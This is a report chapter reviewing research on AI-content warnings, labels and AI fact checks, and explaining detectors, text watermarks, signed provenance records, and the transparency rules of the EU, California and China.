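Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, measured belief in true statements. They had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each of 54 general questions: one correct, one with a subtle fabrication and one with an obvious fabrication. To the question of what colour the sun is when seen from space, the correct answer was white and the subtly wrong one was pale violet. The obviously wrong answer was neon green, with the added claim that space agencies were keeping this secret.

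In January 2024, 419 Americans each rated the accuracy of 18 answers on a scale of 1 to 5. About half of them saw every answer with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information. The warning was modelled on the one ChatGPT displayed at the time.

| Answer | Average rating without warning | Average rating with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle invention | 3.29 | 3.13 |
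| Obvious invention | 2.56 | 2.30 |

With the warning, the gap between ratings of the correct answers and the average rating of the two wrong ones grew from 1.05 to 1.29 points, so the warning helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones without creating general doubt. But people still rated the subtle inventions slightly above the middle of the scale, and the warning did not make them less willing to share wrong answers.

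The videos about AI that Tulin and colleagues showed to Canadians instead made people call more news fake, without making them better at telling true from false. This may be because the Canadians could barely tell the true items from the false ones to begin with, whereas Nahar's participants could often spot a wrong answer even without a warning. A warning may prompt people to use knowledge they already have, but only add doubt when they have none. This would fit the exception Levine makes for people who know the background to a claim. It does not explain why Liao and Sundar's warning icon failed even with an implausible claim about ginger and cancer, but perhaps people overlooked the icon.

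Two-thirds of the answers in Nahar's experiment were wrong, so participants were usually right to take the warning seriously. On a real chatbot, most warnings would appear beside correct answers, and users might learn to ignore them.

### Distrusting AI and still believing the article

Making people distrust AI does not necessarily protect them from what it writes. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,223 participants in total, that measured how far a misleading article by an AI influenced readers' reasoning. Before reading the article, some participants received a message designed to lower their trust in AI-generated information. In the first experiment, others saw a simple disclaimer that such information may be misleading, or a message designed to raise their trust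 in it.

The message against AI lowered general trust in AI-generated information in both experiments, but it did not significantly reduce the article's influence. The disclaimer and the trust-raising message made no difference either. The second experiment also tested debunking, which means correcting the article's content after people have read it. Debunking reduced the article's influence, but removed it completely only when combined with the earlier message.

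The message against AI probably failed because readers were not relying on the author's reputation. The article influenced them whether they thought a person or an AI had written it, so lowering their opinion of AI could do little to reduce that influence. The outcome measure may also explain why this result is less encouraging than the panel's meta-analysis. Someone can rate a source as low in credibility and still use what she learned from it to answer a later question.

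False claims usually keep some influence on readers even after a good correction. Spearing and colleagues describe a large literature on this continued influence effect and find little consensus on whether it is better to warn people beforehand or correct them afterwards. Warnings have the advantage that they can be given without knowing which falsehood a reader will meet. To debunk a claim, somebody has to find it, check it and reach the people who read it, which is feasible for a widely shared article but not for a paragraph that a chatbot wrote for one person.

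### Labelling origin and labelling falsehood

A disclosure label marks a text as made by or with AI, while a fact-check label marks its claims as false. In the earlier example of a feed with 1,000 posts, 300 of them machine-written, a perfect disclosure label would appear on 240 true posts and 60 false ones, and would leave the 35 false human posts unmarked. A perfect fact-check label would appear only on the 95 false posts, but someone would have to check all 1,000 to apply it. Disclosure labels take much less work because a platform can apply them without checking any claims.

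*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with almost 5,000 participants in total. The first, run in late summer 2023, directly compared AI labels with "false" labels. Americans saw 16 news headlines, half of them true. Half were the original headlines, and ChatGPT had written the other half from the same articles. Depending on their group, participants saw no labels, AI labels on some or all of ChatGPT's headlines, AI labels on some human headlines as well as ChatGPT's, or "false" labels on the false headlines. They rated either how accurate each headline was or how willing they would be to share it, from 1 to 6.

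| Label | Where it appeared | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | ChatGPT's headlines | −0.17 |
| AI-generated | Human headlines, by mistake | −0.18 |
| False | False headlines | −0.56 |

The AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of true and false headlines by similar amounts, so it did not help people tell them apart. Without labels, people rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones. The "false" label lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.58 points and did not significantly affect ratings of true ones, which would widen the gap to about 1.9 points.

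The AI labels made readers doubt only the labelled headlines. People who had seen them trusted news and journalists as much as before, and they did not rate unlabelled headlines differently. Altay and Gilardi found no evidence that readers took a missing label as a sign that a headline was genuine. Researchers had worried about this effect, which would be a serious problem because no platform can label everything.

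The label also roughly cancelled an initial advantage for ChatGPT's headlines. Without labels, participants rated them 0.23 points more accurate than the human versions of the same stories, and labelling them removed 0.21 points. Human headlines had no such advantage but lost about as much when the researchers mislabelled them, so the label did not just correct for any undue credibility that ChatGPT's polish gave its headlines.

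The second experiment, in March 2024, tested what people think an AI label means. The label had no significant effect on ratings when participants learned that AI had improved the style of a journalist's article or written a first draft from a journalist's sources. It lowered ratings when they learned that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, and by about the same amount when they received no explanation. People seem to assume that no human was involved unless told otherwise.

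A vague label therefore penalises people who use AI lightly. The disaster victim who has a model correct her grammar would get the same label as a website that generates its articles automatically, and readers would probably assume a model had written her text too. Newspapers have a similar reason not to disclose their use of AI, which may help explain why Russell and colleagues found so few that did.

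### What a label should tell readers

A label on a false post should probably make clear that the post is false. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested various label wordings in two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image that had circulated online. After a short unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

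| Experiment | Label | Change in belief (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI-generated | −0.14 |
| 1 | False | −0.23 |
| 1 | Manipulated | −0.27 |
| 2 | Altered and could mislead | −0.28 |
| 2 | AI-generated and could mislead | −0.34 |

Every label reduced belief, but the plain "AI-generated" label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. In the first experiment, the labels "false" and "manipulated" did make people less willing to share it. People can share a picture because it is funny, even if they know a machine made it.

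The "AI-generated" label best helped people understand how the image had been made. This creates a dilemma for platforms, because people also use a label that only describes an image's origin to judge whether the image is true. The most effective wording in the second experiment stated both that the image was AI-generated and that it could mislead, though adding the warning about misleading content helped less than that warning would have on its own.

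The AI label had about 60 per cent of the effect of the "false" label here, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. In Altay and Gilardi's experiment with headlines, it had less than a third of the effect. The AI label may have done relatively better here because it was applied to images. A photograph of an event is evidence that the event happened, and a viewer who learns that AI made the picture loses that evidence, but a sentence about the event can be just as true if a machine wrote it. Labels that work reasonably well for fake photographs may therefore be much less useful for fluent false text.

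All the posts were misleading, so the experiments could not show how much the labels would harm accurate posts. Some participants said they hadn't noticed the label at first, and people scrolling through a busy feed would probably miss it more often.

### Labels that people believe and then ignore

Much of the research on labels uses volunteers from online survey panels, who may know more about AI than most people. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, instead used a random sample of 3,861 British adults. In mid-2024 they showed everyone an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page, and told half of them at the end that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. It also slightly reduced interest in the policy, but did not reduce support for it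 or increase concern about misinformation in general.

Half of the participants had first read a short explanation of generative AI and its use in news. This weakened the label's effect, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The results imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by roughly 0.24 points among people without the explanation and only 0.08 among those with it. If familiarity with AI has the same effect, labels will do less damage to the credibility of accurate texts as people get used to the technology, but they will also be less useful against false ones.

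A text that readers rate as less accurate can still influence them just as much. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument about one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model had written it, another that a human policy expert had, and a third nothing about the author. About 95 per cent of those who saw the AI label believed it.

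The messages moved support for the policies by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI label made no significant difference. The true difference between the AI label and no label is unlikely to be more than about two points in either direction, or a fifth of the messages' effect. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the messages were or whether they would share them. Older people, however, were less persuaded by messages attributed to AI than by those attributed to a human expert.

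Labels lowered perceived accuracy in the other experiments but not in this one. The wording may be responsible, because platforms are unlikely to use a label as flattering as "expert AI model". Readers also have little besides the label to go on when judging a headline, whereas an argument gives reasons they can assess for themselves. Gallegos and colleagues corrected factual errors in the messages by hand, so their participants had good grounds for being persuaded. The experiment does not show that a label would have as little effect on an argument full of fabricated claims, though Spearing's results with a misleading article suggest that it might.

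AI labels can also weaken accurate corrections. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes studies in which people found AI-written corrections of health misinformation stronger in logic and emotional appeal than human ones, but less persuasive when labelled as AI-written. Strong arguments partly offset this effect. In another study in the review, 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model, and their belief in the theories fell further if they thought they were talking to a person. A rule requiring labels on all machine-written text would apply to such corrections too.

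### Fact checks by ChatGPT

A fact check can help readers judge both true and false claims, provided it is correct. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* with 2,159 Americans and 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group saw human fact checks below the headlines, and another saw fact checks by ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. A third group could click a button to see ChatGPT's verdict, and a control group saw only the headlines. Within each group, some participants said whether they believed the headlines and others said whether they would share them.

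ChatGPT recognised 90 per cent of the false headlines, which sounds impressive until one looks at its verdicts on the true ones.

| | Judged true | Unsure | Judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

ChatGPT confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports in a reanalysis of the data that ChatGPT was right 52 per cent of the time if "unsure" counts as a wrong answer. A program that called every headline false would have scored 50 per cent.

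In a feed of 900 true items and 100 false ones, a checker that labels 20 per cent of true items and 90 per cent of false items as false would label 180 true items and 90 false ones, so two-thirds of its labels would be wrong. Even if it judged 95 per cent of each kind correctly, about a third of the items it labelled false would be true.

ChatGPT's fact checks did not improve readers' ability to tell true headlines from false ones. The gap between the shares of true and false headlines they believed was 4.5 percentage points smaller than in the control group. The difference was not significant, but the plausible range runs from a loss of 10 points to a gain of only 1. The human fact checks increased the gap by 18 points.

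When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in the headline fell by 13 percentage points. When it expressed uncertainty about a false headline, belief rose by 9 points and willingness to share the headline rose by about 10. It often did so by writing that the event was possible but that it had no information about it, which readers may have taken as mild support. The result for uncertain verdicts on false headlines rests on only two headlines, so it needs to be replicated. People also became 11 points more willing to share true headlines that ChatGPT had confirmed, but it confirmed very few.

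The human fact checks raised belief in true headlines by almost 16 points but hardly changed belief in false ones. If the experiment had used only false headlines, it would have shown almost no benefit from these fact checks. If readers already doubt a good deal of accurate news, as Stefkovics and Gere found in Europe, confirming true reports may improve discernment more than exposing false ones.

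The experiment does not show that people are inherently better fact-checkers than machines. Participants knew when ChatGPT had written a fact check, but those who saw human-written ones learned only that they would receive fact-checking information, so distrust of AI may account for part of the difference. More importantly, GPT-3.5 is now very old, and current assistants can look up recent news about which it could give only uncertain answers. Fewer errors should mean less harm, though Masimov's test shows that newer checkers still reject some correct claims.

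Participants who could click a button to see ChatGPT's verdict on a headline opened slightly more than half of the fact checks on average, though most people opened either nearly all of them or only a handful. Those who opened the fact check on a false headline were more likely to believe the headline than those who didn't, even when ChatGPT had correctly labeled it false. People may have clicked mainly on headlines they already found plausible, so this difference does not show that the fact checks misled them.

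### Who checks posts now

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its programme with professional fact-checkers in the United States and introduce Community Notes, a system that X already used. Users propose short notes that correct a post or add context, and other users rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if users who have usually disagreed with each other in past ratings agree that it is helpful.

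That condition makes it difficult for one political side to attach notes to whatever it dislikes. Meeting it also takes time, and a note on a divisive subject may never get enough support. If three-quarters of a false post's readers see it before a note appears, and the note halves belief among the rest, the total number of people who believe the post falls by only an eighth. In the experiments on fact checks, by contrast, every participant saw the check together with the headline, so the results measure the effect of a check that arrives on time.

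Since 2025, X has also let AI programs write notes, while people still decide which ones appear. The programs could produce notes within minutes, but if they propose many more than people can rate, good notes may have to compete for raters' attention, as research papers do in Kuhle's model. Full Fact instead uses AI to help professionals, and its 2026 report describes building tools that let small teams work at the scale of the internet.

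Many people on X skip the notes and ask its chatbot, Grok, whether a post is true. They often treat the reply as authoritative, according to The Debrief. In 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism found that Grok 3 gave wrong answers to 94 per cent of questions asking it to identify news articles, while Grok 4 later did very well on Stanford's multiple-choice news questions. Neither result is a good guide to how often Grok is right about a disputed post. These users resemble the participants who could open ChatGPT's verdict with a button, and they have no simple way to recognise a wrong answer.

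Meta is relying more on disclosure labels. In December 2026 it announced that Facebook and Instagram would limit the reach of unlabeled realistic AI-generated images, video and audio (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*). Accounts that repeatedly break the rule will no longer be recommended to new audiences. Images with only minimal edits need no label, which should spare some people who use AI lightly. But the rule concerns how a post was made, so a misleading AI video can keep its reach if its creator labels it. The announcement also does not mention written text.

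## Detectors, watermarks, provenance records and disclosure laws

To identify machine-written posts and label them, a platform can use software that looks for a machine's typical style, a hidden pattern that the AI company added, or a signed record attached to the file. Short pieces of plain text are difficult for all three methods. Since August 2026, European law has required AI companies to mark the text their systems write, and some publishers must either label such text or have a person check it. Some of these measures can help readers decide how far to trust a text, but none establishes whether it is true.

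### How a detector reaches its verdict

A detector is usually a language model that developers train on thousands of texts labelled "human" or "machine". It gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and training adjusts its internal numbers until most machine texts score near 1 and most human ones near 0. The developer then chooses a cut-off, and the detector flags any text that scores above it. A higher cut-off wrongly flags fewer human texts but misses more machine-written ones.

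Suppose the word "crucial" appears in 40 per cent of a model's paragraphs and 10 per cent of people's, and their writing is otherwise identical. Given a single paragraph, a detector's best rule is to flag it if it contains the word. This correctly classifies 40 per cent of the machine paragraphs and 90 per cent of the human ones, an average of 65 per cent. Given a text of ten paragraphs, the detector can flag it if at least three contain the word, which raises the average to about 88 per cent.

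The general limit on this average is

best possible accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the two kinds of text differ. It is 0 if they are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. For the single paragraph it is 0.3. No detector that relies on the text alone can beat this limit, which is why short posts are harder to classify than essays.

Text from today's models still has enough recognizable patterns for a good detector such as Pangram to work well on long passages, though performance can be much worse on unfamiliar material, such as the bilingual web pages that Visokay and colleagues tested. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, describes such detectors as not yet mature enough to meet the legal requirements on their own. A detector can work well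 on long passages and still fall short because the law requires methods that can withstand paraphrasing, translation and deliberate attacks, and also covers pictures and sound.

Users can easily misread a detector's score. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an instructor who pastes an essay into a detector and gets the result "98% AI-generated". The 98% might be the probability that a machine wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that looks machine-written.

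A large share of even an accurate detector's accusations can be false if few people have used AI. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human ones. If machines wrote 100 of 2,000 essays, the detector flags 95 of those and 19 human ones, so one accusation in six is false. If machines wrote only 20, about half the accusations are false.

### Writers whom detectors wrongly flag

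False alarms affect some writers more than others. *Who Wrote This?* describes a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 per cent of the essays. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the essays, and at least one detector flagged 89. When the researchers had an AI improve the essays, the rate fell to 11.6 per cent.

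The likely reason is perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable each next word is to a language model. People writing in a second language tend to use common words, which are easy to predict, and so do language models. These detectors are now old, and the rates probably don't apply to current ones. Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, later reported that its results differed for non-native writers only on texts of under 300 words, a range that includes most emails and posts.

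Autistic people have also reported frequent false accusations of using AI. To test this, Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, collected about 60,000 Reddit posts from 13 communities for autistic people and 12 general ones. OpenAI's GPT-2 detector flagged 1.9 per cent of the posts from the autism communities and 1.5 per cent of the others. After the researchers accounted for length and other features, the odds of being flagged were 25 per cent higher for posts from the autism communities. Because these posts were shorter on average, the researchers repeated the test with about 33,000 posts cut to 300 words. The rates were then 1.7 and 1.2 per cent, and the odds were 50 per cent higher for the autism communities.

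The difference is four or five extra flags per 1,000 posts, and its cause is uncertain. Perplexity was no lower in the autism communities, so the explanation for non-native writers does not seem to apply. The researchers could not confirm who was autistic, and some of the flagged posts may have been machine-written. The detector dates from 2019 and was built to recognise GPT-2, so the result is weak evidence about products such as Pangram.

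Old detectors may still be in use. Chambers and Kelley briefly tried a free detection website and got exactly the same scores as from OpenAI's 2019 program. They also cite a 2024 survey in which two-thirds of American teachers used detectors regularly. The harm extends beyond schools. They mention a professor who was falsely accused of having AI write emails and attributed the accusation to being autistic. Someone whose ordinary style attracts suspicion could lose trust in every written exchange, much as the wrongly suspected Airbnb hosts did.

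### Hiding a pattern in the words

A watermark is a signal that the AI company adds while the model is writing, so that detection doesn't depend on guessing from style. In a simple version, which researchers at the University of Maryland proposed in 2023, the software uses the previous word and a secret key to split the vocabulary into favoured words and the rest, then makes the favoured words slightly more likely. After "apples keep bread", for example, "soft" might be on the favoured list and "fresh" not, so the model would write "soft" a little more often than usual. The next word gets a new list. The lists look random to a reader, but anybody with the key can reconstruct them and count how many favoured words the text contains.

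The test compares this count with what chance would produce.

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of words, g is the number of favoured words among them, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on each favoured list. If γ is 0.5, a 200-word text without a watermark should contain about 100 favoured words. If it contains 130, the excess is 30. The square root, which measures how much the count normally varies, is about 7.1, so z is about 4.2. About one in 90,000 texts without a watermark would score that high.

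The same proportion of favoured words is much weaker evidence in a shorter text.

| Words | Favoured words (65%) | z | Chance of such a score without a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26 | 1.9 | 1 in 35 |
| 100 | 65 | 3.0 | 1 in 740 |
| 200 | 130 | 4.2 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 400 | 260 | 6.0 | 1 in a billion |

If a platform scanned a million human-written posts and flagged every post that scored 3 or more, it would wrongly accuse about 1,350 people. It could avoid this by raising the cut-off to 4.2, but would then miss most watermarked posts of 100 words.

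Editing also weakens the signal. Each favoured list depends on the previous word, so changing one word can spoil two comparisons. If somebody changes 50 scattered words in the 200-word text, about 100 comparisons return to chance, so the expected number of favoured words falls to 115 and z to 2.1. Rewriting the whole text with a second model that has no watermark would remove nearly all of the signal.

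Watermarks are hard to add to text that allows little choice of words. After "the capital of France is", a model has only one good choice, and pushing it towards another word would make the answer false. Quotations and computer code also leave little freedom. People who download an open model and run it themselves can delete the step that adds the watermark. A missing watermark is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote the text.

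The presence of a watermark can also mislead. A mayor whose genuine email leaked could ask a chatbot to reword it slightly, circulate the new version and cite its watermark as proof that the email was forged.

### SynthID-Text and what followed

Google's SynthID-Text was the first text watermark in large-scale use. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, by Dathathri, See and colleagues, described it in *Nature* in October 2024. The software chooses each word through a small tournament. The model might draw eight candidates, with likely words drawn more often and sometimes more than once. A secret key is used to score the candidates, which compete in pairs. The higher score wins each pairing, and after three rounds one word is left. To test a text later, the software recalculates the scores and checks whether they are higher than chance would produce.

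Google tested a text watermark on nearly 20 million answers from its Gemini chatbot, some watermarked and some not. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users were about the same for both. This is strong evidence that a watermark need not make answers noticeably worse, but Google did not test how often the watermark can still be detected after people edit an answer and post it. Google also published the code so that other developers could use it.

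OpenAI was more hesitant and had not released a text watermark in 2024. One reason it gave was that a watermark might stigmatise people who rely on AI to improve their writing, such as non-native speakers. In 2026, Google and OpenAI both signed the European code of practice, which requires text watermarks. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names OpenAI, Apple and NVIDIA among Google's partners on AI transparency. But SynthID also marks images, audio and video, so these partners may not be using it for text.

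### Signed records

A provenance record is data attached to a file that describes where the content came from and how it was changed. To sign an article, a newspaper uses software to compute a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one letter. The software then produces a signature from the hash and a private key that only the newspaper holds. Anyone can use the newspaper's public key to check whether the signature matches the article. A forger can copy the signature, but it will not match a different text.

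The most prominent standard for provenance records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The European code encourages AI companies to use relevant standards for recording where content came from. IPTC, the standards body for news metadata, interprets this as a reference to C2PA.

A photograph and its provenance record are usually in the same file, so forwarding the file passes on both, although many platforms remove the record and a screenshot doesn't include it. Text normally loses its record, because people paste the words into a message and this copies only the characters. A reader who finds the signed original can compare the two, but shortening a quotation or changing a comma makes the signature fail. The code therefore requires signed records for text inside a PDF, a Word document or a web page, but not for free-form text, which cannot carry them.

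An AI company could instead log everything its model writes and compare suspicious texts with the log. The code allows this as an optional extra and limits the log to the model's output, so that logging does not become a reason to store what users asked. But the output alone can reveal a lot about someone who asked about an illness or a divorce.

### Proving who sent a message

Because machine-written text is hard to trace, it may be more practical to prove who a message came from. Many mail servers already sign outgoing email with a key that belongs to the sender's domain, so the recipient's software can check that a message from a bank's address came from the bank. A newspaper or government office can sign its announcements in the same way.

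Verifying individuals is harder, since many have good reasons to stay anonymous. One proposal is a digital personhood credential, which an authority would issue after checking once that the applicant is a real person. She could then use it to prove that she is a distinct human being without revealing her identity. The profile owner who writes twenty admiring comments in different voices would need twenty credentials. However, people could sell their credentials, and those without identity papers might be shut out.

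Neither kind of proof shows that the sender wrote the words. *Who Wrote This?* treats recognising machine-like text and certifying that a particular person wrote it as separate tasks, and a signature does neither. A bank employee can sign a chatbot's answer as easily as her own. This may matter less for trust than it seems, since the bank is responsible for the message either way and customers can complain if it is false.

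Signatures help known senders most, because they stop impostors from using the reputations that Kuhle's readers rely on. An honest newcomer who signs everything she writes still has no reputation for readers to judge her by.

### Marking and labelling in Europe

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to make its output detectable as AI-generated and to mark it in a form that software can read. It also requires organisations and professionals to add a visible label when they publish AI-generated text to inform the public "on matters of public interest".

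Both duties began on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed part of the first. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems on the market by 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output. That deadline passed only days ago, so it is too early to know how many comply.

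The marking duty covers plain text, with some exceptions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt single words, captions, computer code, grammar correction and translation, but not summaries or substantial rewriting. If the disaster victim has a model correct or translate her message, it should therefore go unmarked, at least if the software can distinguish a correction from a rewrite.

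The code of practice sets out how companies can comply. Image files and documents need both a signed record and a watermark. Free-form text needs only a watermark, which companies must add to texts of more than 200 tokens, even though it may be less reliable there than in very long texts. Companies must offer free detection tools, but because of this lower reliability they may restrict the tool for free-form text to verified experts, such as journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. An ordinary reader who gets a suspicious email may therefore be unable to check it for a watermark. Experts may have to try each company's tool in turn, because signatories have until February 2027 to make their tools work together.

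Signing the code is voluntary. As of 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed the part on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Chinese developer DeepSeek and xAI, which developed Grok, were not on the list. The law still applies to them if they offer their systems in the EU, but they would have to show compliance another way.

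### Label it or check it

Article 50 comes closest to requiring accuracy in an exception to its visible-label duty. Publishers can omit the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. Under the guidelines, human review must include at least fact-checking. Correcting spelling is not enough, nor is having a second AI system review the article while an editor glances at the grammar. The exception no longer applies if a model makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text.

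Many of the machine-written American articles that Russell and colleagues checked would probably not qualify. A review that included fact-checking should have caught the newspaper's error about how often it comes out. Self-published books are covered too. In the guidelines' example, an AI-generated book on climate change would need a label because no competent person has reviewed it.

Publishers can therefore choose between labelling a text and checking it. Article 50 does not forbid them from publishing a false article with a label. But the label could be more informative to readers than the labels in most experiments, because it would often appear on text that nobody had properly checked. A missing label would be less informative, since people can publish their own unchecked writing without one.

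Publishers also have a reason to exaggerate how carefully they check, because labels make readers doubt true reports as well as false ones. Fines may discourage this. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, they can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But regulators would have to establish what an editor did before publication, which is hard to reconstruct from the article. The guidelines are also not binding, so a court could decide that a lighter review is enough.

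The labeling duty excludes much of the text in which people encounter unintended falsehoods. Private letters and messages in small groups do not count as published, and a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user does not need a label either. The chatbot must make clear that it is an AI, unless this is obvious, but someone who asks a chatbot how to store bread already knows that. Individuals who post AI text for personal, non-professional reasons are exempt, and platforms that only distribute other people's posts have no duty under Article 50 to label them.

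### California and China

California's 2024 AI Transparency Act applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must put hidden marks in the images, video and audio they generate, offer users a visible label and supply a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment moved the start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large platforms from 2027. The marking duties do not cover text, so a news site written entirely by machine can comply without marking its articles.

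China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, cover text as well as images, audio and video. AI services that write or converse must put a visible notice at the beginning, the end or another suitable place in the text, and a hidden record in the file's metadata. Users who post AI-generated content must declare it. Platforms must check for the hidden record, and label a post as suspected AI content if they find other signs of generation. This gives platforms a much larger role than they have under Article 50, but exposes human writers to the detection errors described above. Users can ask a service for text without the visible notice if they accept responsibility for labelling it themselves, and the service must keep a record of the request.

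| | EU, Article 50 | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 2 August 2026, with marking delayed to 2 December for older systems | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
| Covers plain text | Yes, except very short text | No | Yes |
| Exception for human editorial review | Yes, from the visible label | No | No |
| Requires accuracy | No, but review must include fact-checking | No | No |

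China's 2023 measures on generative AI services require providers to take effective steps to make generated content more accurate and reliable, but providers don't have to guarantee that any particular answer is true. The measures also restrict political content, so what counts as false may depend partly on what the government permits.

### Why origin is not truth

The main objection to all these safeguards is that they help establish who or what wrote a text, when readers need to know whether it is accurate. For example, each court filing with invented citations already carried the name of the lawyer or litigant who submitted it. A signed record would have confirmed the name, and a watermark might have revealed the use of a chatbot, but only looking up the cases could show that they did not exist.

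People have long used what they know about a source to decide what to believe. Few readers can check a report of an earthquake, but many know which newspapers usually report such events accurately. The names on the court filings also allowed judges to punish the lawyers responsible afterwards.

This reply is more convincing for some kinds of origin than for others. In the earlier feed of 1,000 posts, a reader who learns that a machine wrote a post should raise her estimate of the chance that it is false from 9.5 to 20 per cent, so the post is still probably true. If she learns instead that it came from an account that is wrong half the time, or from one that is wrong once in 100 posts, she has a much better idea of what to do. Knowing the sender helps more because a particular sender has a record that she can look up or remember, while "written by AI" covers a very wide range of texts.

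Proof of who sent a message and a label saying that AI generated it can have opposite effects on readers. One example in the European Commission's guidelines is an AI-generated post in which a weather institute warns of a storm. Proof that the institute sent it gives people a good reason to take shelter, while the AI label might make some of them hesitate, even if the forecast is right. The institute can leave out the label if an official checks the warning first, but even a short delay could matter when a storm is approaching.
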